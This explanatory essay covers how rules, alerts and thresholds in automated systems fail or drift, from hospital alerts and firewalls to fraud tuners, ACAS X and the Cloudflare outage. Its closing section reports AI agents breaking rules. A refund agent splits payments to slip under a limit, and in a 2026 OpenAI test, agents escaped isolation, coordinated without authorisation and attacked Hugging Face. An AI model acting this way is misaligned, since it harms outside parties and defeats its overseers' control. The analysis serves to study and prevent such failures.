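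The lead alert is a case of drift. Someone added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule without specifying which values should match, so the software always treated the conditions as false. The researchers suspect that an employee meant to edit another rule. The change log that staff kept by hand showed no edits to this rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

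The amiodarone alert began to miss patients even though nobody had changed the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, and the alert applied only after a year of treatment, so the error had no effect for the first year. Over the whole period, the alert appeared about 29 percent less often than it should have. Software that retunes thresholds automatically might correct for a shifted base rate, but it would not have fixed a rule that checked for the wrong code.

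The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had seen at least one such fault, and 19 saw one at least once a year. The most common contributing factors were software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, each named by 18 officers. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every fault before it reached users. The officers were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey does not measure how common the faults are across hospitals. It may also undercount the faults, since 24 of the officers had learned of faults from users, who rarely report an alert that fails to appear.

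Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns of faults across organisations and record systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases related to how a medicine is given, such as by mouth or on the skin. A common cause was a list that included routes by which a drug does not reach the whole body.

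### Errors in firewall rules

A firewall decides which connections may enter or leave a computer network, and companies often add to its rules for years. A 2004 study by Avishai Wool found that more complex rule sets had more errors. His *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009) repeated the work on 84 rule sets for firewalls from two manufacturers, checking for 36 kinds of error. Of these rule sets, 42 percent let outsiders reach Microsoft file-sharing services, which internet worms often attacked, and more than 60 percent contained a rule allowing some machines to use any service at any destination. Rule sets on newer versions of the firewall software did not have fewer errors.

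For one manufacturer, Wool measured complexity as the number of rules times the number of network connections, plus the number of machines and groups that the rules refer to. The typical number of errors was about

8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10,

so a tenfold increase in complexity went with about eight more kinds of error. A firewall with 200 rules, 8 connections and 400 machines or groups has a complexity of 2,000 and about 16 kinds of error.

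Wool recommends using several small firewalls instead of one large one. If a company could split a firewall with 16 errors into four equal parts, each with 50 rules, 2 connections and 100 machines or groups, each part would have a complexity of 200 and about 8 kinds of error. An attacker would find half as many openings into any one part of the network, but the company would have about 34 errors to fix in total.

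The formula describes a correlation, and companies with complicated networks might make more errors however they arranged their rules. The firewalls in the sample may also be worse than average, because they came from companies that bought software to audit them.

Newer figures come from FireMon, which sells tools for managing firewall rules. Infosecurity Magazine cites its finding that no traffic matched 69 percent of rules during the measurement period, that 45 percent had no owner or explanation, and that 17 percent duplicated or overrode one another. TechRadar's *Is your company firewall up to scratch?* reported earlier FireMon figures of 30 percent unused and 62.6 percent without an owner or documentation. The two sets probably differ because of their samples or definitions rather than real changes in companies' rules, so neither is reliable as an industry average. Both still suggest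 that companies often cannot say why a rule exists.

### Why rules accumulate

Security teams also use detection rules, which search computer logs for signs of an attack and alert an analyst. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced 6,859 of them and found that maintainers had revised the logic of about 56 percent. For roughly a quarter to a third of the rules, revisions alternated between catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms without settling.

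When a rule raises too many false alarms, maintainers usually add an exclusion, such as "ignore this backup program". *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) counted exclusions in Sigma, one of the two collections that Long and Evans studied. Over nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. About 87 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years.

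Some of those exclusions may still be right, so their age alone does not prove neglect. But exclusions lasted at least as long on rules that were the collection's only protection against a type of attack, which suggests that nobody was reviewing the riskiest ones first. Of the exclusions that named a file or its location, 64 percent would let an attacker with no special privileges escape detection by choosing the right file name.

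Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that someone has the job of adding exclusions when false alarms pile up, but no one is responsible for removing them. Whoever removes an exclusion has to find out why it was added, whether that reason still holds, and whether anything now depends on it.

Employees also have little to gain from deleting an old rule. Suppose a bank adds 50 rules a year and takes ten minutes to check each one against an existing rule. Each old rule then requires more than eight hours of checking a year, which costs about 500 dollars at 60 dollars an hour. If deleting the rule has a 1 percent chance of causing a 20,000-dollar problem, the expected cost is 200 dollars, which the bank recovers within five months. But the employee who deletes it does not receive the savings and may be blamed for any problem. If the bank skips the checks, keeping the rule appears to cost nothing.

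The reasons for rules are also forgotten as staff leave. If 15 percent of staff leave each year, a rule's author has a 44 percent chance of still being there after five years and a 20 percent chance after ten.

### A maintenance procedure

Seven steps address these problems.

1. Owner. Each rule belongs to a job, not a named person, so that responsibility passes on when someone leaves. The owner receives complaints and warnings about the rule and decides on changes.
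2. Recorded reason. The record states what harm the rule prevents, which data and codes it relies on, and what would make it unnecessary.
3. Expiry date. An exception ends on that date unless the owner renews it. A protective rule stays in force, but the owner has to review it.
4. Firing counts. Software counts how often each rule acts and reports sudden rises and silences.
5. Replay. Before a change, software runs the old and new settings on past cases and lists the cases they treat differently.
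6. Comparison. Software regularly compares the settings on every machine with the approved record.
7. Tested rollback. Staff practise returning to the previous settings before they need to.

The table gives the likely effect of each step on three of the cases.

| Step | Knight Capital | Lead alert | Amiodarone alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Somebody would have had the job of reading the 97 emails | Somebody would have had to explain the missing alerts | Whoever changed the code would have known whom to tell |
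| Recorded reason | Power Peg had no purpose after 2003, so Knight could have deleted it | A condition about smoking would have looked absurd in a rule for two-year-olds | A search for code 40 would have found the rule |
| Expiry date | Yearly reviews would have raised the question of Power Peg at least eight times | A yearly review could have found the fault within a year | Little help, because the rule still looked right |
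| Firing counts | Comparing orders leaving the router with orders entering it would have revealed the fault within seconds | The silence would have stood out within days | The decline was too gradual to stand out |
| Replay | A retest in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped | The alert would have disappeared in the replay | Only a replay with newly entered patients would have helped |
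| Comparison | It would have found the eighth server before the market opened | It would have found the undocumented conditions | There was no difference to find |
| Tested rollback | A rehearsal could have shown that removing the new code restarted Power Peg | Staff could have restored the old rule without backup tapes | No help, because nobody had changed the rule |

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the events of August 1. But people miss things when they check. Suppose a technician forgets 1 server in 500, and a firm updates eight servers every week. The chance of at least one missed server in a year is 57 percent. A second person who catches nine mistakes in ten lowers it to 8 percent. Software can compare every server every day. This works only if it reads the settings on the machines, since a log kept by hand may be wrong, as it was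 at the hospital.

Expiry dates work only if owners review the rules instead of renewing them automatically. A yearly review of 1,000 rules at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, about an hour every working day. An owner who cannot spare that time can review the riskiest exceptions more often and the others less. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest starting with broad exclusions that an attacker could easily satisfy. Palo Alto Networks' *Top 13 Firewall Best Practices* recommends tagging each rule with its creation date, who approved it and when it needs review.

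A change to a rule can also change how often it should fire, so *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of about 30 million alerts at a security operations center, calculated false alarms per day separately for each revision of a rule. The length of silence that should trigger a warning depends on how often the rule normally fires. If 201 alerts each fire five times a day on average, warning after one silent day would produce more than one false warning a day across the whole set, while warning after two silent days would produce about three a year. The lead alert normally fired about 200 times a day, so either threshold would have caught its silence, though the hospital would have to allow for quieter weekends.

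A low count also means different things for different rules. If nobody has used a firewall rule that allows connections, deleting it is probably safe. But a pressure vessel's shutdown system should almost never act, so only a test can show that it still works.

Test cases would also have caught the amiodarone fault, but only if staff had created them in the same way as new patients. A test patient created before November 2009 would have kept code 40, so the alert would still have worked. The hospital would have needed a new test patient after every code change, with a start date for the drug more than a year in the past.

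Replay has to cover every rule, including those that nobody meant to change. If an employee did edit the lead alert by mistake, testing only the rule they meant to edit would not have revealed the error. The invented bank could use replay before lowering its limit on first payments from 5,000 to 4,000 dollars. If the new limit would have held another 8,000 payments a day last month, the daily total would rise from about 26,000 to 34,000, more than the bank's reviewers can handle. Replay cannot predict how fraudsters will respond to the new limit.

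A rollback has to reverse everything that changed together. Knight restored the old code, but the orders still carried the flag with its new meaning. Staff should also stop the system before they try to repair it. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The bank's guidance could allow any engineer on duty to stop the refund agent without asking a manager, and require them to stop it before changing its settings.

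Few organisations can do all of this for every rule. *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts* (Wright, Ash and colleagues, 2018) lists 47 practices from a panel of experts, who acknowledged that some hospitals lack the staff and money to adopt them all. A small organisation could begin with the daily comparison and the firing counts, because software can do most of that work.

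## Letting software adjust the thresholds

A fraud threshold goes out of date when the fraud rate changes, and a yearly review is too slow to respond to a wave of fraud that lasts a month. Software can adjust the threshold instead. The methods below are ordered by how much control they take from people, starting with the least.

| Method | What people choose | What software chooses |
|---|---|---|
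| Feedback rule | The alarm rate | The threshold, day by day |
| Search | A score, and which settings may vary | The combination of settings with the best score |
| Computed policy | A model of how events unfold, and the cost of each outcome | What to do in every situation |
| Rules written by a language model | A goal in words, and tests | The rules, including what they refer to |

### Holding the alarm rate constant

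The simplest tuner raises the threshold when there are too many alerts and lowers it when there are too few, which suits a bank with a fixed number of staff. Suppose the invented bank expands to 625 reviewers, who can check 100,000 payments a day, and its tuner holds alerts at that number, or 1 percent of payments. If fraud then rises from 0.1 percent of payments (10,000 a day) to 3 percent (300,000 a day), the alerts could catch only a third of it, even if every alert were a fraud.

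The next table assumes the same bell-curve scores as the earlier threshold calculations.

| Per day | Fraud at 0.1%, tuner on | Fraud at 3%, tuner on | Fraud at 3%, threshold left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (likelihood ratio) | 13 | 350 | 13 |
| Alerts | 100,000 | 100,000 | 312,000 |
| Frauds caught | 7,400 | 97,000 | 222,000 |
| Frauds missed | 2,600 | 203,000 | 78,000 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 7% | 97% | 71% |

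The tuner moved the threshold the wrong way. More fraud produced more high scores, so the tuner raised the threshold 27-fold to keep the number of flagged payments at 100,000. Under the cost and base-rate formula, the threshold should have been cut 31-fold. Without the tuner, the bank would have flagged more than twice as many frauds, but it would have had to hold more payments than its reviewers could check.

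The usual reports would show a normal number of alerts and a rise from 7 to 97 percent in the share that turn out to be fraud, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement. Checking the 100,000 most suspicious payments is still the best use of the reviewers' time. The harm is that nobody learns that the bank needs other measures, such as a temporary block on payments to new payees.

Two other figures would have revealed the wave. One is the threshold itself, since a 27-fold rise should be noticed. The other is the number of fraudulent payments in a random sample of released ones. Reviewers would normally find none in a sample of 1,000, but during the wave they would find about 20. Checking the sample takes 1 percent of their day.

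### Searching for the best settings

A search program tries many combinations of settings and keeps the one with the best score. The bank might let it vary five limits and score each combination on last month's payments, with a penalty of 1 point for every honest payment stopped and 200 for every fraud missed. The program would adjust the limits in the right direction during a fraud wave, because missed frauds count against a setting. But people would no longer choose any individual limit, and the program may tighten one and loosen another in a way nobody would have considered.

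Late reports can skew the software's calculations. If victims have reported only 60 percent of last month's frauds, fraud looks rarer than it is, and the calculated threshold comes out about 1.7 times too high. Chance can skew the results too. Suppose the program tries 1,000 equally good combinations, and chance shifts the measured cost of each by about 2 percent. The one with the lowest measured cost will look roughly 6.5 percent cheaper than it is. Testing that combination on a different month removes this error.

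Some scores are slow to compute because each trial needs a large simulation. In these cases, the program can fit a quick approximation, called a surrogate model, to the results so far and use it to pick the next settings to try. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers using surrogate models to tune the costs in ACAS X, the system designed to replace the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners.

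### From written rules to a computed table

The existing equipment, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), acts mostly in the last minute before a possible collision. The software chooses a direction and issues an instruction, such as "Climb, climb", called a resolution advisory. Pilots still fly the aircraft, but they must give the advisory priority over air traffic control.

TCAS chooses its advisories using hand-written logic. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they would soon pass too close, it works out what would happen if the pilot waited five seconds and then began a standard climb or descent, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation. Then it selects the gentlest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. Engineers added many more rules to cope with poor sensor readings, changes of direction and several aircraft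 at once.

These rules are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that engineers needed nearly six years to develop and validate TCAS version 7.1, which made only a few changes. The rules also depend on pilots following the system's advisories. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS advised one crew to climb, but the pilot followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other crew was also descending, as TCAS had advised. The logic did not allow the reversal that would have separated the aircraft, and they collided.

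For ACAS X, nobody writes a rule about when to climb. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, rests on three things that engineers supply:

- a description of the situation, or state: the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the last advisory, and the time until they are too close horizontally;
- a motion model, which gives the probability of each next state, with random accelerations by the other aircraft and random delays by the pilot;
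- costs, which are large for a near collision (within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally) and small for issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it.

A program called a solver then computes the expected cost Q(s, a) of choosing advisory a in state s. It starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet and works backwards, one time step at a time, using

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′).

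Here c is the cost of the advisory, P is the motion model's probability that s′ comes next, and the minimum is over the advisories available in s′. Suppose, with invented costs, that a near collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 10. If silence leaves a 2 percent chance of a near collision, its expected cost is 20. If climbing cuts the chance to 0.4 percent, its expected cost is 10 + 4 = 14, so the best action is to climb. If the engineers had set the cost of an advisory at 20, climbing would cost 24 and silence would be the better choice.

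*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that this calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and filled a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X uses the stored table instead of repeating the calculation. Once a second it estimates the probability of each state, weights the stored costs by those probabilities, adds a few costs for matters the model leaves out, such as descending close to the ground, and picks the advisory with the lowest total cost.

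### Nine attempts at a cost function

The first table was safer than TCAS in simulation, but pilots would not have accepted it. Holland and colleagues, who worked on the system at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describe nine rounds of revision over fifteen months.

| Compared with TCAS | First version | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of near collision | Substantially lower | 59% lower |
| Reversals of direction | Nearly 5 times as many | About two thirds fewer |
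| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More | 28% fewer |

In one simulated encounter, the first version reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal in the same encounter. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds, to reduce disruptive climbs and descents.

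The engineers tested each version on millions of encounters generated from nine months of radar data, replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an advisory, and examined hundreds of encounters one by one. ACAS X was supposed to match or beat TCAS on every measure, but the ninth version strengthened its advisories 6 percent more often than TCAS. The engineers attributed this to gentler first advisories that sometimes had to become firmer. All these figures come from the system's developers, who used simulated pilots.

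Flight tests followed. Katz and colleagues report that 279 scripted encounters during development revealed several performance problems, and that engineers adjusted the traffic alerts and the tracking software after a nine-month evaluation across the United States. RTCA, the American body that sets standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X on September 20, 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). Both systems broadcast a report each time they issue an advisory, so regulators can keep checking them in service.

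### What became harder to inspect

An engineer could read any single rule in TCAS, although it was difficult to predict how the rules would work together. In the ACAS X table, an engineer cannot tell whether an entry is wrong by reading it. Because the table covers millions of states, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) uses regions in which an advisory is provably safe instead of verifying each entry.

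Instead of reading the table, engineers inspected it in other ways, such as plotting slices that show the advisory for each altitude difference and time to collision. One plot surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years because it showed that the table delays the alert when two aircraft are at nearly the same height. Waiting a little shows which aircraft will end up above, so the system is less likely to choose the wrong direction. The plots also helped engineers see why an early version was doing worse than TCAS in some situations.

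*Adaptive Stress Testing* used a learning program to search for the most likely ways ACAS X prototypes could fail. Such a search finds cases a person would not think of, but it doesn't prove that there are no others.

These methods are good at finding wrong behaviour in situations that somebody simulated. An early version issued over a third more advisories than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, because the motion model did not cover them. Only tests that included parallel approaches, recorded or simulated, could show this. The engineers added a separate table for such approaches.

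### Rules written by a language model

In the last method, software chooses even which factors the rules refer to. The bank would give a language model past cases and a goal, such as "stop fraud without burdening honest customers", and the model would write the rules. They might use factors nobody at the bank had thought of measuring.

Unlike a model that interprets a standard for each payment, this one produces rules that staff can read, test on old cases and delete. But it still has to interpret the goal, as the models that wrote European Union provisions in formal logic did.

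People can check only so many rules. If a model adds 500 rules to an existing set of 100, there are 174,750 new pairs to check for interactions, which would take one person more than 14 years at ten minutes a pair. A model might also write one narrow rule for each past fraud, such as a ban on one payee account. Those rules would score perfectly on last month's cases but catch no new fraud. The bank could cap the number of rules and judge them only on payments made after the model wrote them.

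### Bounds on tuning

A hard outer limit is a value the tuner cannot go past. If the bank's alarm-rate tuner had been unable to raise the threshold above 30, the fraud wave would have produced about 234,000 alerts on the first day. The reviewers could not have handled that many, but the bank would have known something was wrong.

A limit on the rate of change gives people time to notice a problem. If the tuner may raise the threshold by at most 10 percent a day, it needs five weeks to get from 13 to 350, and the alert count is too high throughout. The limit does not help against slow drift, because increases of 1 percent a day multiply a threshold 38-fold in a year. The bank can rarely recover a wrongly released payment, so it could let the threshold fall faster than it rises.

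During a frozen period, the tuner is not allowed to change anything. The bank needs a frozen period when it tries out a new rule. If the new rule generates 20,000 alerts, an active tuner will raise the threshold until 20,000 others disappear, and the rule will seem to have added none. Bad data, for example during an outage, is another reason to freeze the tuner. ACAS X is frozen throughout every flight, and its table changes only when somebody uploads a new version.

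Requiring human approval is the most flexible way to bound the software's changes, but it loses its effect fastest. A person who receives a small proposed change every morning will soon approve them all, as users of coding agents do with permission prompts. Approval works better when it is required only for the few changes that would cross a limit.

Outer limits also need revision, and they constrain sophisticated software as much as simple software. On January 29, 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but TCAS issues no resolution advisories below a certain height. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says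 that this limit kept the crew from receiving instructions that could have helped them avoid the helicopter.

ACAS Xa would have done no better. Neal Suchy, who manages the programme at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a hearing that both systems "would have only provided a traffic alert" with their current limits, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*. A prototype of the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, would have warned the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision.

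The altitude limits exist because advisories near a busy airport can distract crews at a bad moment. A trial of TCAS before its wide release led engineers to raise the lowest altitude at which it could alert. The NTSB now wants the limits lowered in ACAS Xa, and it has objected to a bill that would only require the FAA to evaluate whether that is feasible. A solver cannot settle this dispute because people have put these altitudes outside its control.

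### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can use a predetermined change control plan to approve changes to a medical device before anyone knows exactly what they will be. A manufacturer normally has to submit a new application for a significant change. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that a manufacturer that includes such a plan in its first application may make the changes described there without submitting a new one. The law firm expects these plans to be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

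Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts of a plan:

1. the planned modifications;
2. the method for developing, validating and implementing them;
3. an assessment of their effects.

The FDA published a draft of its guidance in April 2023 and a final version on December 4, 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), it covers all three routes to market: approval for high-risk devices, clearance for devices similar to existing ones, and classification of new types. It also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.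 The guidance shows what regulators will accept, but not how well the changes work in hospitals.

Suppose a program flags chest X-rays for a disease. Its plan might let the manufacturer move the threshold between 0.30 and 0.45 for new scanner models, as long as the program then detects the disease in at least 92 percent of 200 test patients who have it. The plan would not cover detecting a second disease.

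The plan has to fix the number of attempts at the test as well as the pass mark. A version of the software that really finds only 90 percent of cases has about a 21 percent chance of passing. If the manufacturer may try ten such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 90 percent.

The bank could use the same format for its tuner. Senior staff would approve one document that states which limits the tuner may move, how far and on what evidence, and who is told about it. Any other change would need their approval.

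### Whether control moves to the objective

The history of ACAS X partly supports the view that people lose no control when software takes over the thresholds, because they control the objective instead. When the engineers disliked the reversals, they raised a penalty in the objective, and there were fewer reversals. They produced nine versions in fifteen months, while one TCAS update took nearly six years. This comparison makes ACAS X's development look faster than it was, because the fifteen months cover only the tuning. Formal research began in 2009, nine years before RTCA accepted the system.

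But the engineers could not have written down the right objective at the start. Their first one, which rewarded safety and few alerts, sounded sensible but produced ten reversals in 21 seconds. They learned what they wanted by looking at bad results. The final costs are the numbers that happened to produce behaviour that experts accepted, not a considered judgement of how bad a reversal is compared with a collision. The infinite cost on repeated reversals is a conventional rule expressed as a cost, much like TCAS's own limit of one such reversal.

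Part of the control also lay outside the objective. The motion model mattered as much as the costs, as the parallel runways showed. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that logic optimised for pilots who always respond in the same way can become less safe when real pilots' responses vary. People also chose the list of possible advisories and the altitude limits. They could compare the new system with TCAS, and had records of more than 100,000 encounters in which TCAS had issued an advisory. A firm automating a decision for the first time has no such comparison and will find it harder to tell whether its objective is a good one.

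The alarm-rate tuner is the clearest counterexample. The bank stated its objective exactly, the software met it every day, and about 200,000 frauds a day went through. To keep control, the bank has to examine what the software does with the objective, a kind of work the ACAS X engineers did nine times. If reviewers looked at 300 payments that the old and new settings treat differently, at three minutes each, every change of objective would take 15 hours of staff time.

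## Cases the rules did not foresee

The engineers who built ACAS X saw most of its bad results in simulation and could change the penalties it assigned to different outcomes before an airline flew with it. But no simulation covers every case, so rules that pass every check can still fail in service on one that nobody imagined.

### Why no list of rules is complete

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known explanation of why rules leave some cases unsettled in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor, and rereading the rule does not help. Hart called this open texture. A general word has a core of clear cases and an edge where people can reasonably disagree.

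He traced the problem to two human limits. Lawmakers cannot know every combination of facts that the future may bring, and they have not decided what they want in cases they have not imagined. The people who wrote the park rule wanted peace and quiet, but they never considered how much of it to give up for children with toy cars. Better prediction would help with the facts, but someone would still have to make that choice.

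Economists study the same problem in contracts. A contract is incomplete if it does not say what each party must do in every situation that might arise. The parties may fail to foresee a situation, find it too costly to write down, or know that no court could check what happened. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argue that the objective designers give a machine is like a contract and will have gaps for the same reasons.

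Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the reward does not account for it, the robot knocks it over. A worker's contract would not mention the vase either, but the worker would walk around it, knowing what an employer or a court would think of the breakage. Shared norms and laws fill the gaps in human contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect gaps and look for ways to let machines draw on the same norms.

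Language models have since learned a great deal about human norms from text, and a robot that used one would probably avoid the vase. This knowledge fills many small gaps in the rules, but it does not settle cases like the toy car, where people have not yet decided on the answer.

### How often the specification is at fault

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), studied the causes of control system failures. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the results for 34 incidents. The number of incidents in each row below is calculated from the percentages.

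| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

In 15 of the 34 incidents, the main fault lay in what people had asked the system to do. With so few incidents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 61 percent, even if they were a random sample. They probably were not, since HSE's *Out of control* (2003) used case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. The analysis is also old, and has not changed since the first edition in 1995.

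Rules can also fail because they were poorly specified, in cases that their designers could have foreseen. O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter of the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a water supply for firefighting with an alarm that sounded when the pressure fell. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm stayed silent. The designers wanted to know whether water was available, but they measured pressure, which is usually present when water is available. Listing the ways to lose the water could have quickly revealed this gap. A sensor on the valve would have detected the shutoff, but not a blockage further along the pipe.

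### A friendly aircraft that fitted the criteria

Just before midnight on March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot's computer classified objects on its radar by preset criteria. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters such as the battery's own, included the object's flight path and its failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. As the Tornado began its descent, its path fit the criteria, and it did not answer the signal. The crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired,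 in accordance with their rules of engagement.

The criteria were very broad because they drew on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose 2,000 friendly aircraft pass for every real missile, and 1 in 50 has a dead IFF system, which leaves 40 silent friendly aircraft per missile. If 1 in 20 of those fits the flight path in the criteria, 2 friendly aircraft look like missiles for every real missile. If only 1 in 1,000 fits, there are 25 real missiles for every friendly aircraft that looks like one.

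Tighter criteria have a drawback too, because they would miss a type of missile that nobody knew Iraq had. The broad criteria were an attempt to allow for such unforeseen cases.

Air crews already had a procedure for flying with a broken IFF system, but they could use it only if they knew about the fault. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's rules of engagement did not prevent an attack on a friendly aircraft whose IFF was silent.

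A second, unencrypted IFF code, which all coalition aircraft used, might have been another check. The battery had not loaded the codes, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The same power failure might have prevented a reply anyway. Whoever planned the return route had also not allowed for the position of the Patriot batteries.

The crew's training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The remedies included a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with a control authority after each take-off. Both reveal a fault before a decision depends on it, so neither requires anyone to predict the next accident.

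### A limit with no plan for exceeding it

The Patriot missile system applied its criteria to an object they should have excluded. At Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, a limit worked as written, but the software had no sensible way to respond when something exceeded it.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) is the chief executive's account. One Cloudflare product uses a model to score how likely each request to a website is to come from a bot. The model reads a file of "features", the traits it uses to judge a request, and Cloudflare replaces the file every few minutes to keep up with new bots. To save time, the software reserved memory for at most 200 features. It was using about 60, so the limit seemed generous.

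At 11:05 that morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that built the feature file had never specified a database, because it previously had access to only one. It now returned duplicate entries, and the file passed 200 features. The effect on a customer's traffic depended on which version of the software handled it.

| | Newer version | Older version |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the oversized file | Stopped with an error | Kept running and scored every request zero |
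| Effect on customers | Visitors saw error pages | Sites that blocked bots turned away many genuine visitors |

An engineer probably would not have chosen either response. The zero was arguably more misleading, because customers' rules treated it as a real score. A separate value for "no score available" would have let those rules handle the case differently.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but traffic was not mostly back to normal until 14:30. The database change was going out gradually, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate systems, happened to fail at the same time, which made this seem more likely. Staged release did not help, because only the database change was staged, and each file it produced went quickly to the whole network.

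### When the system finds the gap itself

An ordinary program encounters a gap in its rules only by chance, but a system that searches for ways to reach a goal is likely to find the gap if it offers an easier route.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 ways of completing a task obeys every rule but defeats the rules' purpose, and that these ways score best. A system that picks one way at random will defeat the purpose in 0.01 percent of tasks. If it tries 1,000 random ways and keeps the best-scoring one, it will do so in about 10 percent of tasks, and with 10,000 tries in about 63 percent.

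The invented bank's refund agent is allowed to pay up to 500 dollars at a time. If a customer is owed 900 dollars and the payment system refuses a single payment, the agent might pay 450 twice. Both payments satisfy the rule, although the bank set the limit so that staff would see large refunds. Fraudsters split payments in the same way, but the agent can do it without anyone intending to get around the limit, just by trying again after a refusal.

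Agents may also break rules to reach a goal. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills when some of its agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents communicated without authorisation, went beyond the scope of their tasks and rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

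Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and spent a total of six days at OpenAI (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and that roughly 700 had taken part in the attack.

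Some of these agents noted that an action was probably unauthorised and took it anyway, while others refused to take part. The test ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later evaluation, the company found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI measured this itself, and the evaluation concerned the kind of behaviour already known from the incident.

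The controls prohibited certain actions, but the agents' training had not reliably taught them what to do when they could not succeed. OpenAI now says that an agent with a broken or impossible task should ask for clarification or stop safely, and is training models to do so.

The scoring has to make stopping worthwhile. If an agent earns 1 point for a solution and nothing otherwise, it never gains by stopping, however small its chance of success. If it earned 0.2 points for stopping, it would do better to stop whenever that chance fell below 20 percent, but it would then abandon hard tasks that it could solve one time in six. Rewarding it for stopping only when it correctly reports that a task is impossible reduces this problem. Graders then have to know which tasks are impossible, which they can ensure by including some that they have made impossible themselves.

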